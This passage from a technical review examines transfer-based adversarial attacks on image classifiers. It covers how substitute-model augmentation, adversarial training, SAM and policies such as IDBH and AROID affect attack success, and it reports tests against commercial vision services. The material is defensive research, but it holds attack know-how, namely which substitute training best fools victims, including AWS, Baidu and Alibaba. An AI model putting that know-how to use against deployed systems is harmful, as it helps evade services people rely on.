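For a Mixup victim, switching from a standard to a Mixup substitute raised the cosine between the two models' gradients from 0.038 to 0.160, so a very small step along the substitute's gradient would raise the victim's loss about four times as much. Yet the full attack's success rate fell from 69.3% to 54.4%.

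The cosine describes only the attack's starting direction, and how long that direction stays useful depends on the substitute's smoothness. Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 substitutes less smooth, so its better starting direction may not have stayed useful for long.

Against a victim trained with CutMix, attacks from a substitute also trained with CutMix succeeded 54.6% of the time, while attacks from one trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation succeeded 97.6% of the time. Both substitutes had the same cosine similarity to the victim at the original image (0.064), so this similarity can't explain any of the 43-point gap. Smoothness is a likely cause, since SAM and Jacobian regularisation both increase it.

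Smoothness can't fully explain this, however. Label smoothing also made substitutes smoother, and the matching substitute had a slightly higher cosine similarity with its victim than the standard substitute did (0.022 versus 0.014). By both measures the matching substitute should have transferred better, but it did 26 points worse. The choice of attack may be part of the reason, since label-smoothed substitutes did relatively better with AutoAttack than with PGD against standard victims, but the crossed experiment has no AutoAttack results.

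In the tables, cosine similarity correctly predicts the order of attack success among the three substitutes for the Cutout victim and the mildly adversarially trained one. For the three victims trained with mixed or softened labels, the matching substitute's rank by success always differs from the one its similarity predicts, while the other two are in the expected order. This again suggests something unusual about substitutes trained on such labels.

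Gradient similarity also fails to predict transfer success when the substitute stays the same and the victim changes. The standard substitute had a cosine of 0.141 with the standard victim and 0.014 with the label-smoothed one, but fooled both about equally often. One reason is that the cosine doesn't measure the length of the victim's gradient or the distance to its decision boundary, and a perturbation poorly aligned with the gradient can still succeed if the boundary is close. The strong correlations between similarity and success in the earlier experiments came from comparing many substitutes against one victim, so they don't show that a victim with unusual gradients is safe.

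Mixup substitutes transferred better to a victim also trained with Mixup than to a standard one. They fooled the Mixup victim 54.4% of the time and a standard VGG16 victim between 27.6% and 49.1% of the time, depending on the strength of Mixup. Sharing the augmentation probably recovered part, but not all, of the success the attacker had lost to Mixup.

### When matching the victim helps

Two larger studies examined whether attackers should match a victim's adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained standard and adversarial versions of 36 ImageNet architectures, using a perturbation budget of 2/255 for the adversarial versions. Eight of these models served as substitutes and 16 larger ones as victims, and half of each group was adversarially trained. The attack had a budget of 16/255, used momentum, and averaged the gradients over copies of the image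 at different brightness levels. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 adversarial images, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Substitute | Standard victims (%) | Adversarially trained victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

A matching substitute lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained victims by a further 35 points. These victims' lower accuracy on clean images, roughly 59% to 69%, can't explain the difference, because both substitutes attacked the same victims. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on object-level features, such as an animal's head or legs, and that different networks then share the same weaknesses. Their evidence, a visual comparison of which pixels influence a few networks, illustrates this explanation but doesn't test it.

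The adversarially trained convolutional networks used no extra augmentation, while the standard ones used downloaded weights from various training recipes. Augmentation can weaken a substitute, so a difference in augmentation could also explain some of the adversarially trained substitutes' advantage.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist adversarial examples. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows average error rates, which include errors the victims would have made without an attack. The defended substitute is the model with median robustness in the collection.

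| Images | CIFAR-10, standard victims (%) | CIFAR-10, defended victims (%) | ImageNet, standard victims (%) | ImageNet, defended victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| From standard substitutes | 77.4 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| From a defended substitute | 26.8 | 21.3 | 32.4 | 32.6 |

In both studies, defended substitutes worked better against defended victims. Against standard victims, Awad and colleagues did better with adversarially trained substitutes, but Fenaux and colleagues did much worse with defended ones. The strength of the defence probably explains this difference, since adversarial training at 2/255 on ImageNet is fairly mild, and only mild training tends to help against standard victims.

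Fenaux and colleagues chose ten defended CIFAR-10 substitutes, ranging from the least to the most robust, and found no consistent relationship between the substitutes' robustness and how well attacks transferred to other defended models. An attacker may therefore benefit from knowing that a victim is adversarially trained, even without knowing how strongly.

### The value of secrecy as a game

The developer wants to hide any information that helps an attacker choose a better substitute. Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of this secrecy with a game in which the developer chooses a standard or defended victim and the attacker chooses a standard or defended substitute. The attacker's payoff is the victim's error rate. For VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also averages gradients from nearby images, the ImageNet payoffs are:

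| Attacker's substitute | Standard victim (%) | Defended victim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the developer announces a defended victim, the attacker uses a defended substitute and gets 36.41. If the choice stays secret, the developer can sometimes use a standard victim to keep the attacker guessing. Let $q$ be the probability of a standard victim. The best value makes both substitutes equally good for the attacker:

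$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q).$$

This gives $q\approx0.215$ and an expected error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the expected error rate of the developer's model by 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure raised this rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, disclosure raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not change it on CIFAR-10.

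Fenaux and colleagues regard this as evidence that transparency can noticeably harm security, but the effects are small, partly because the attacker in the game already knows how often developers defend their models. Secrecy would help more against an attacker who wrongly assumes that the victim is standard. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM examples gave defended victims an error rate of 15.7% when made on standard substitutes and 29.5% when made on a defended one, so that mistake would lower the error rate by about 14 points.

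The same reasoning applied to Mixup gives an even clearer answer. Using the success rates of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the payoffs are:

| Attacker's substitute | Standard victim (%) | Mixup victim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| Mixup | 27.6 to 49.1 | 54.4 |

The standard substitute is better against both victims, so the attacker would choose it with or without knowing whether the victim was trained with Mixup. Hiding the use of Mixup therefore doesn't help the defender in this game. The same is true of CutMix and label smoothing. For Cutout, guessing correctly might gain the attacker up to 3 points in an untargeted attack, if that difference is real.

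An attacker who can train a substitute with SAM and Jacobian regularisation has even less reason to guess the victim's augmentation, since that substitute fooled each of the four augmented victims at least 94% of the time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that SAM combined with one of two forms of input regularisation was the best choice for every victim in the crossed experiment, including the adversarially trained ones, though for those, knowing about the defence would still help the attacker choose between the two forms.

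### Preparing for an unknown victim

The M3D attack of Zhao and colleagues offers another way to avoid guessing. Its starting point is a bound on the error of a targeted attack, meaning how far the victim's answers are from the attacker's chosen class:

$$\mathcal E(h_b,f_t)\le\hat{\mathcal E}(h_s,f_t)+\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\hat{\mathcal E}(h,h')+\Omega.$$

Here $h_b$ is the victim, $h_s$ the substitute and $f_t$ a function that always returns the target class. $\mathcal H$ is a set of classifiers that perform well on the task, and the second term on the right is the largest disagreement between any two of them on the adversarial images. $\Omega$ is a smaller statistical term. If an image makes all good classifiers predict the target class, the attacker doesn't need to know which of them is the victim or how its developer trained it.

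M3D approximates this with two substitutes. It trains them to classify clean images correctly but disagree as much as possible on the adversarial images, while the generator learns to make both predict the target class. Two networks with the same architecture can't represent every good classifier, so the method doesn't guarantee success against an unknown victim. It helped most against the victim with the most unusual training, which used only stylised images. Success against that victim was 24.2% with one fixed substitute, 31.5% with two trainable substitutes, and 65.4% when those two were also trained to disagree. Against a standard VGG-19 victim, the rates were 71.3%, 76.9% and 92.4%.

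None of these experiments trained the victim with RandAugment or AutoAugment, so they don't measure how much an attacker would gain by guessing the policy or a defender by hiding it. Results for Cutout and AugMix, which also keep the original label, suggest that the gain would be small at ordinary strengths. Results for the victim trained only on stylised images suggest that an extreme policy could matter more, especially if the network rarely sees a normal photograph during training.

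## Experiments combining augmentation with adversarial training

Augmentation alone barely protects a victim model against white-box attacks at 8/255, so a developer who wants real protection usually uses adversarial training. Early attempts to combine the two were disappointing, but since 2021 several studies have used augmentation to raise the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by about two to four percentage points, often raising clean accuracy too. Augmentation helps mainly by reducing a kind of overfitting typical of adversarial training, so it adds little when the training set is very large.

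### Robust overfitting

In standard training, a network can usually keep training long after it fits its training images without getting worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that continued adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% just after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust test accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

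The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them throughout training and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For a PreAct ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images.

Neither Cutout nor Mixup did better. At the best strength of each, networks trained to the end reached 51.2% robust accuracy with Cutout and 50.9% with Mixup. Weak augmentation didn't prevent the overfitting, and strong augmentation made the task too hard to learn. Adding either one to early stopping raised robust accuracy by at most about half a point. The only clear improvement came from 500,000 extra photographs labelled by a standard classifier, which raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

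### CutMix with weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation does help when combined with weight averaging. This technique keeps a second set of weights $\theta'$ next to the weights $\theta$ in training and updates it at every step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta,\qquad \tau=0.999.$$

The finished classifier uses the averaged weights, which mostly reflect the last 1,000 or so training steps, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 512. If robust accuracy falls during those passes, the average includes increasingly worse networks, but if augmentation keeps it steady, the average combines equally good networks that make different mistakes. Averaging the weights of such networks works somewhat like averaging their predictions. In one CutMix run, three snapshots had about the same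 robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly.

Rebuffi and colleagues augmented each image before computing the adversarial perturbation, because augmenting afterwards would destroy part of it. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its adversarial version. The table shows their results for Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, all with weight averaging. They evaluated the models with a combination of two self-adjusting PGD attacks and MultiTargeted.

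| Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 84.3 | 54.4 |
| RandAugment | 86.7 | 55.5 |
| Mixup | – | 55.6 |
| AutoAugment | 86.5 | 55.7 |
| RandAugment without three operations | 86.3 | 56.5 |
| CutMix | 86.2 | 57.5 |
| CutMix and the shortened RandAugment | – | 58.1 |

Without weight averaging, CutMix reached about 52.5%, slightly less than random crops (53.7%). With averaging, it also raised the robust accuracy of a much larger network, Wide-ResNet-70-16, from 57.1% to 60.1% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 87.3%. On the smaller ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but clean accuracy fell by 2.6.

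These gains don't appear to come from gradient masking. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack found no adversarial images that the others had missed, and robust accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that CutMix beats Mixup because it preserves the fine detail inside each patch.

### RandAugment's grid in adversarial training

Rebuffi and colleagues tested RandAugment with one, two or three operations per image at four magnitudes, for 12 settings in all. The best setting was only one point more robust than random crops. AutoAugment's published policy, which came from a search for clean accuracy, did about as well.

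They then trained networks with one operation at a time. Colour inversion, which their software included but the original RandAugment does not, lowered robust accuracy by five to seven points relative to the median operation. Posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels, lowered it by up to four points, and solarising, which inverts only the bright pixels, by up to two. Removing these three operations and repeating the grid search raised robust accuracy by another point, so the choice of operations mattered about as much as using RandAugment at all.

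*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) trained ResNet-18 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which a few classes have most of the images. Of the operations in RandAugment, only contrast improved robustness by itself. Solarising and two automatic contrast adjustments clearly reduced it, but including them in the full pool still helped. The paper concludes that RandAugment works through the variety of its images. Variety may be especially valuable when some classes have few examples, but this test used only PGD, which can overstate the robustness of augmented networks.

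### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, explained such mixed results by separating two properties of an augmentation. They measure hardness with a network $M$ that has undergone adversarial training on unaugmented images:

$$\text{hardness}=\mathrm{Rob}(M,D_{\text{test}})-\mathrm{Rob}(M,D'_{\text{test}}).$$

$\mathrm{Rob}$ is robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, and $D'_{\text{test}}$ contains the augmented test images. If rotating the images lowers $M$'s robust accuracy from 45% to 35%, the rotation has a hardness of 10 points. Diversity is how varied the changes are at a given hardness. It increases with more kinds of operation, more positions for a blank square or a wider range of strengths.

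Li and Spratling tested 12 transformations, most of them at seven levels of hardness. Harder augmentation generally reduced robust overfitting. Up to a point, it also raised robust accuracy but usually lowered clean accuracy. Beyond that point, both accuracies fell because the network could no longer fit the images. More diverse augmentation generally improved both.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) gives a related reason why complex policies can fail. It found that AutoAugment shifts adversarial images farther than natural ones in a neural network's feature space. A policy that suits standard training may therefore be too hard for adversarial training.

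Li and Spratling designed an augmentation policy called IDBH, short for "improved diversity and balanced hardness". It flips the image, crops it, applies one colour or shape operation and erases a random rectangle, each with its own probability. The cropping step, Cropshift, cuts out a region and puts it at a random position on a blank background. They chose the probabilities and strengths using a grid search for robustness.

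The table compares augmentation policies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, without weight averaging. Wide-ResNet-34-1 is a narrow, low-capacity network. "Best" is the most robust version of the model during training, and "final" is the last version.

| Augmentation | Wide-ResNet-34-1, best (%) | PreAct ResNet-18, best (%) | PreAct ResNet-18, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 45.1 | 48.2 | 42.5 |
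| TrivialAugment | 42.1 | 48.8 | 48.6 |
| AutoAugment | 42.6 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| IDBH | 46.2 | 50.7 | 50.0 |

AutoAugment and TrivialAugment nearly eliminated robust overfitting in PreAct ResNet-18, but they hardly raised its peak robustness, and they made the narrow network less robust than flips and crops did. The narrow network's clean accuracy was also four to five points lower with them, which suggests that these augmentations were too hard for it. An earlier study had reported a large gain in robustness from AutoAugment, but Li and Spratling showed with AutoAttack that most of that gain was not real.

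IDBH improved the clean accuracy of PreAct ResNet-18 from 82.5% to 84.0%. On the much wider Wide-ResNet-34-10, it raised clean accuracy from 85.9% to 88.6% and robust accuracy from 53.4% to 55.8%. Adding weight averaging and a method that seeks flatter minima raised robust accuracy to 58.2%. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) used IDBH in a different training recipe and found no gap between the best and final versions of the model.

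### AROID: a policy for each image

The search for IDBH needed a full adversarial training run for every candidate policy. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2024), in *AROID*, avoid this by learning the policy while the classifier trains. A second network, the policy network, takes a training image as input and outputs probabilities for four choices:

1. whether to flip the image (2 options),
2. whether to apply Cropshift, and how strongly (16 options),
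3. which colour or shape operation to apply, if any, and how strongly (108 options), and
4. how much of the image to erase (11 options).

AROID draws one option from each list, so an image can undergo any of 38,016 combinations. The probabilities of the options differ between images and change during training, whereas a RandAugment setting is the same for every image throughout.

The policy network has three objectives. Let $\hat x$ be the augmented image and $\hat x_{\text{adv}}$ its adversarial version. The classifier in training has weights $\theta$, and a fixed network trained without augmentation has weights $\phi$. Vulnerability $V$ and affinity $A$ are

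$$V=L(\theta,\hat x_{\text{adv}},y)-L(\theta,\hat x,y),\qquad A=L(\phi,\hat x,y)-L(\phi,x,y),$$

and the policy network tries to maximise $V-\lambda A$. It thus favours augmentations that leave the classifier open to attack, but not those that make the image hard to recognise. For example, suppose the attack raises the classifier's loss on an augmented frog from 0.6 to 1.9, and the augmentation raises the fixed network's loss by 1.0. With $\lambda=0.3$, the score is $1.3-0.3=1.0$.

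The third objective, diversity, penalises probabilities that are too low or too high. For convolutional networks, the limits are 0.9 and 4 times the average, so each of the 16 cropping options should have a probability between about 5.6% and 25%. Without the diversity objective, the policy settled on a few options, and the robust accuracy of PreAct ResNet-18 fell from 50.6% to 22.5%. Removing the vulnerability objective lowered it by only 0.6 points, and removing the affinity objective lowered it by 1.2.

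Many image operations have no usable derivative, so AROID learns by trial and error. It tries eight random augmentations of an image, scores each one, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. It does this once every five classifier updates.

On CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18, AROID took 9.5 hours on an A100 GPU, while the IDBH search took 413 hours for 80 policies. AROID's time seems to include training the classifier, because cutting the work of learning the policy to an eighth reduced the total only to 6.2 hours. The two totals imply just under 6 hours for ordinary adversarial training and just under 4 for learning the policy. At that rate, the 12 settings of Rebuffi and colleagues' RandAugment grid would take about 70 hours. Even a small search space can therefore take a long time to search when each setting needs its own adversarial training run.

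The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255, again without weight averaging. ViT-B/4 is a vision transformer.

| Augmentation | Wide-ResNet-34-10, clean (%) | Wide-ResNet-34-10, robust (%) | ViT-B/4, clean (%) | ViT-B/4, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 85.8 | 52.3 | 83.0 | 46.7 |
| CutMix | 86.9 | 53.4 | 80.8 | 47.2 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.4 | 53.9 | 80.6 | 46.4 |
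| AutoAugment | 87.7 | 54.6 | 82.0 | 47.5 |
| IDBH | 88.6 | 55.3 | 85.1 | 49.6 |
| AROID | 89.0 | 55.9 | 87.3 | 51.3 |

AROID produced the most robust models in every setting tested, but its lead over IDBH on the convolutional network was small. The comparison also favours AROID somewhat, because Li and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each network and dataset but used fixed published settings for AutoAugment and IDBH. With weight averaging, AROID's lead over CutMix on Wide-ResNet-34-10 shrank from 2.5 points to 0.6.

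Learning the policy accounts for only part of AROID's gain in robust accuracy. On PreAct ResNet-18, flips and crops gave 48.2% robust accuracy, choosing uniformly at random from AROID's augmentations gave 49.2%, and the learned policy gave 50.6%. The random policy also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, while AROID raised it by 2.2. The learned policy thus did better than random choice on both measures, whereas in standard training TrivialAugment's random choices had matched searched policies.

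The learned policies mostly favoured colour operations and avoided rotation, solarising and posterising, which broadly agrees with the single-operation tests of Rebuffi and colleagues. They rarely erased large areas before epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped. Robust overfitting also typically begins then, so the policies seem to have made training harder when the classifier was likely to start overfitting.

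A developer can save a policy network and reuse it for another classifier with almost no extra computation. A policy learned with PreAct ResNet-18 gave ViT-B/4 a robust accuracy of 50.7%, still higher than with IDBH.

### AugMix and adversarial training

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, which replaces one of the augmented versions in AugMix's penalty for inconsistent predictions with an adversarial image:

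$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x),f(T(x)),f(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big].$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the three predictions differ. $T(x)$ is the AugMix image, and $\delta^*$ is the adversarial perturbation. The classification loss uses only the clean image. On X-ray images, this approach improved clean accuracy and kept the network robust to noise and attacks, but it lowered adversarial accuracy somewhat.

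Yoo and Yoon added AugMix to adversarial training with FGSM at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average error on corrupted images from 24.1% to 15.4% and the error under the $L_2$ attack from 69.2% to 62.9%. Under the $L_\infty$ attack, however, the error rose from 94.6% to 98.4%, even though AugMix produced a flatter minimum, which should have helped according to their theory.

The result is weak evidence of how AugMix affects a well-trained defence, because adversarial training had already failed without it. Adversarial training with PGD typically leaves an error rate of around 50% at this budget. Single-step training can collapse in a way that multi-step training usually doesn't, and that may have happened here.

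### Augmentation beside extra and generated images

More training images also reduce robust overfitting, so they are an alternative to augmentation. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Rebuffi and colleagues, reported gains of 2.5 and 4.1 points in two tests that added images from a diffusion model. Later methods used far more generated images. The table shows how much AROID added to the robust accuracy of Wide-ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of extra data.

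| Extra training images | Flips and crops (%) | AROID (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 55.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 million real | 58.0 | 61.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 million real, longer training | 58.7 | 62.6 | 3.9 |
| 50 million generated | 63.4 | 63.6 | 0.2 |

Adding 500,000 real photographs to the training data did not reduce AROID's gain, but adding 50 million generated images nearly eliminated it. Li and colleagues explain that the generated images had already removed most of the robust overfitting. The effect of augmentation also depends on the network's size. With 500,000 extra photographs, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of Wide-ResNet-28-10 from 63.1% to 62.1%, but raised that of the larger Wide-ResNet-70-16 from 65.9% to 66.6%, a record in 2021.

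By 2024, the leading methods on RobustBench relied heavily on extra data, so augmentation probably contributed little to the top CIFAR-10 results. On ImageNet, however, the strongest recipe that Li and colleagues cited combined RandAugment, CutMix, Mixup and random erasing. Generated images may also be less useful on ImageNet, because one study of standard training found that adding more than about 1.2 million of them reduced accuracy at high resolution. In AROID's own ImageNet test, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 36.2% with random crops, 37.8% with AutoAugment and 40.4% with AROID. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to tune AROID fully on ImageNet, and it scored below the strongest recipe.

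### Transfer attacks on augmented, adversarially trained victims

The main results for CutMix, IDBH and AROID come from white-box attacks and the query-based attack in AutoAttack, so they don't measure transfer. *AugRmixAT* (2022) did test transferred images. Its method makes an AugMix version and an adversarial version of each training image, then blends the original and both versions with another image using Mixup, CutMix or a similar method. A consistency penalty discourages different predictions for the three blends. The weight on the adversarial part of this penalty was 1 for one network and 32 for another.

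The table gives the victims' accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The last two columns show accuracy under transfer attacks from a standard substitute and from one adversarially trained with PGD.

| Victim | Clean (%) | White-box PGD, 20 steps (%) | Standard substitute (%) | Adversarially trained substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 87.4 | 50.5 | 86.6 | 68.7 |
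| AugRmixAT, weight 1 | 98.2 | 53.2 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| AugRmixAT, weight 32 | 89.1 | 57.5 | 88.5 | 75.2 |

The network with weight 1 was the most accurate under both transfer attacks, partly because it started from a much higher clean accuracy. Attacks from the standard substitute lowered its accuracy by 6 points, compared with less than 1 for the other two victims. Attacks from the adversarially trained substitute lowered it by 11 points, compared with 14 for the network with weight 32 and 19 for the TRADES network. These differences fit the earlier finding that adversarially trained substitutes work best against victims trained in a similar way, since a low weight on adversarial images leaves the victim closer to a standard network. None of the substitutes were trained with AugRmixAT, so an attacker who copied the victim's training might do better.

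The white-box figures for the network with weight 1 are also doubtful. Its accuracy was 88.0% under FGSM, 66.2% after ten steps of PGD and 53.2% after twenty, so more steps or AutoAttack might have reduced it further.

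## Tests on commercial image-recognition services

Two studies tested whether augmenting the substitute's training data still affects attacks when the victim is a commercial service whose training is unknown. Mao and colleagues found almost no effect in 2022, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a large one in 2023 and wrote that their results "contradict" the earlier observation. The findings are mostly compatible because the studies used different kinds of augmentation.

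### The 2022 experiment

Mao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. The victims were the companies' own general-purpose models, unlike the digit classifiers in the early query-based attacks on Amazon and Google. For object recognition, the substitutes learned ten ImageNet classes from about 400 images each. For gender classification, the researchers trained substitutes on face photographs and tried to make the services report the wrong gender. They tested this on only three services because Google doesn't offer gender classification.

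The main analysis used 18 ResNet substitutes, which varied in depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), pretraining (ImageNet or none) and training images (raw, augmented or adversarial). Running nine attack algorithms on each substitute gave 162 settings. The study had 180 settings in total, and the other 18 seem to come from a VGG and an Inception network. Each setting used the same 200 photographs, which gave 36,000 adversarial images per task.

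The augmented substitutes were trained with the six label-preserving random transformations listed earlier, including flips, rotations and colour jitter, each applied with probability 0.5. Rotations went up to 30 degrees, the same maximum as in RandAugment. Brightness, contrast and saturation varied by only 10%, much less than in RandAugment's strongest colour changes.

The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, or about 25/255. Mao and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves some visible noise and described the experiment as a stress test.

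### Scoring an answer with several labels

For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. A score based on the top label would call this an error. Mao and colleagues instead listed, for each service and each class $c$, the labels that they would accept as correct. They compiled this list, $M_c$, from the service's answers to unaltered images. They also ignored labels with a confidence at or below a threshold $\sigma$. An answer $P$, which is a set of labels $l$ with confidences $s$, matches class $c$ if

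$$\exists\,(l,s)\in P:\quad s>\sigma\ \text{ and }\ l\in M_c .$$

The confidence threshold was 50% for AWS and Google and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, because the latter two give many of their labels low confidence. The misclassification rate is the share of answers that don't match the true class, and the matching rate is the share of answers that match the wrong class predicted by the substitute model.

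Suppose an attack lowers AWS's confidence in "Baseball" from 78.9% to 45%, which is below the threshold, but leaves "Sports" at 90%. The image still counts as correctly classified if "Sports" is on the list of labels accepted for baseball, as it was in this study. Including broad labels lowers the misclassification rate and raises the matching rate, while a list that is too short does the opposite. Comparisons between services are therefore unreliable, but comparisons between substitutes on the same service are more reliable because they share a list and a threshold.

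### Reading the regression

Mao and colleagues used linear regression to separate the effects of the different choices. In its simpler form, the model is

$$r=a_{\text{service}}+b_{\text{pre}}\,\text{pre}+b_{\text{adv}}\,\text{adv}+b_{\text{aug}}\,\text{aug}+\text{error}.$$

Here $r$ is the misclassification rate for one setting on one service. "Aug" is 1 for a substitute trained on augmented images and 0 otherwise, and "pre" and "adv" mark pretraining and adversarial training in the same way. The coefficient $b_{\text{aug}}$ is the average difference in $r$ between augmented and raw substitutes when everything else is equal. The 162 settings and four services give 648 observations for object recognition.

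The estimate of $b_{\text{aug}}$ was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.005, meaning that augmentation raised the misclassification rate by 0.4 percentage points on average (95% interval about −0.6 to 1.4 points). Other choices had much larger effects. For example, FGSM scored 7.3 points higher than the reference attack, which applies one perturbation to every image.

A larger version of the regression includes an interaction between augmentation and pretraining, which measures how much the effect of augmentation changes when the substitute is pretrained. The interaction coefficient was −0.014 for misclassified objects, −0.011 for matched objects, 0.010 for women classified as men and 0.027 for men classified as women. Because the design is balanced, combining this coefficient with the average effect gives separate estimates for pretrained and non-pretrained substitutes, shown in the last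 two columns of the table.

| Measure | Average rate (%) | Effect of augmentation (points) | Standard error | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects misclassified | 14.0 | +0.4 | 0.5 | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Objects matched | 6.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Women classified as men | 6.0 | +0.8 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Men classified as women | 6.7 | +1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +2.4 |

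The average effects are all small, but the one in the last row may hide a real benefit for pretrained substitutes. For these, augmentation raised the share of men classified as women by 2.4 points, more than a third of the average rate. The paper's text describes the interaction between pretraining and augmentation as insignificant for gender, but the coefficient is three times its standard error and is marked as significant in the paper's table. For misclassified objects, the interaction has the opposite sign. Mao and colleagues concluded that the factors in a substitute's training interact chaotically and that finding a good combination takes trial and error.

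The standard errors are probably too small. The regression treats all 648 observations as independent, but they come from only 18 networks, six of them raw and six augmented, and from the same 200 photographs. Each network was apparently trained only once, so chance differences between training runs could produce some of these effects.

Mao and colleagues also trained the pretrained substitutes differently in the two tasks. For object recognition, they trained only the last layer and froze the rest. Augmentation could therefore change very little in half of the networks, which makes a small average effect less surprising. The largest effect appeared in gender classification, where they retrained the whole network.

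### The 2023 reply

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used Mao and colleagues' code to attack AWS, Baidu and Alibaba with adversarial images made by running PGD on their ImageNette substitutes. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The two budgets for adversarial training are measured as Euclidean (L2) lengths.

| Substitute's training | AWS (%) | Baidu (%) | Alibaba (%) |
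|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| Mixup | 10.8 | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| CutMix | 10.8 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| Label smoothing | 12.0 | 43.0 | 33.6 |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 24.0 | 60.4 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 16.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 |
| SAM with input gradient regularisation | 28.4 | 63.8 | 93.4 |

CutMix lowered the attack success rate by about a third on Baidu and by more than two fifths on Alibaba. These results broadly match the laboratory results for the same substitutes, so Mixup and CutMix reduce attack success against commercial services as well as small academic victim models.

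The published rates have no error bars, but all are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 images per substitute. With that many images, a difference between two substitutes has a margin of error of about 6 points on Baidu and Alibaba and 4 on AWS. The losses from Mixup and CutMix on Baidu and Alibaba, between 14 and 23 points, are far larger than the margin, while the loss of 2.6 points on AWS is within it. These margins don't include variation between training runs, and the paper doesn't give the strength of each augmentation in this test.

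AWS may be less resistant than it looks, or at least its resistance may be harder to measure. At 8/255, all 13 substitutes in the study scored between 7.8% and 11.4% on AWS, so many of these errors could be images that the scoring rule would reject without any attack. If 7% of clean images fail this way, the attack added about 6 points with the standard substitute and 4 with the Mixup one. Mixup would then have reduced the attack's success by about the same proportion on AWS as on Alibaba.

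On AWS, the standard substitute's targeted success rates were 23.0% at 8/255 and 23.8% at 16/255, both oddly higher than its untargeted rates. This is possible because an answer can include both the correct class and the target class. But the targeted rate hardly changed when the perturbation budget doubled, which suggests that many answers would have matched the target class without the attack. Alibaba's targeted rates are easier to interpret. They were 6.4% with standard training, 2.8% with Mixup and 3.0% with CutMix.

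### Whether the studies contradict each other

Zhang, Hu and colleagues dispute the claim that data augmentation and adversarial training "do not show strong correlation" with transfer. The claim is wrong about augmentation in general, since Mixup and CutMix clearly reduced transfer on two services, but it still holds for the six transformations that Mao and colleagues tested.

Cutout was the only label-preserving augmentation that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested on the services. In untargeted attacks it scored 48.4% on Baidu and 13.0% on AWS, and in targeted attacks it scored 6.8% on Alibaba. These scores are all within the margin of error of the standard substitute's. The two studies therefore roughly agree wherever their augmentations are similar.

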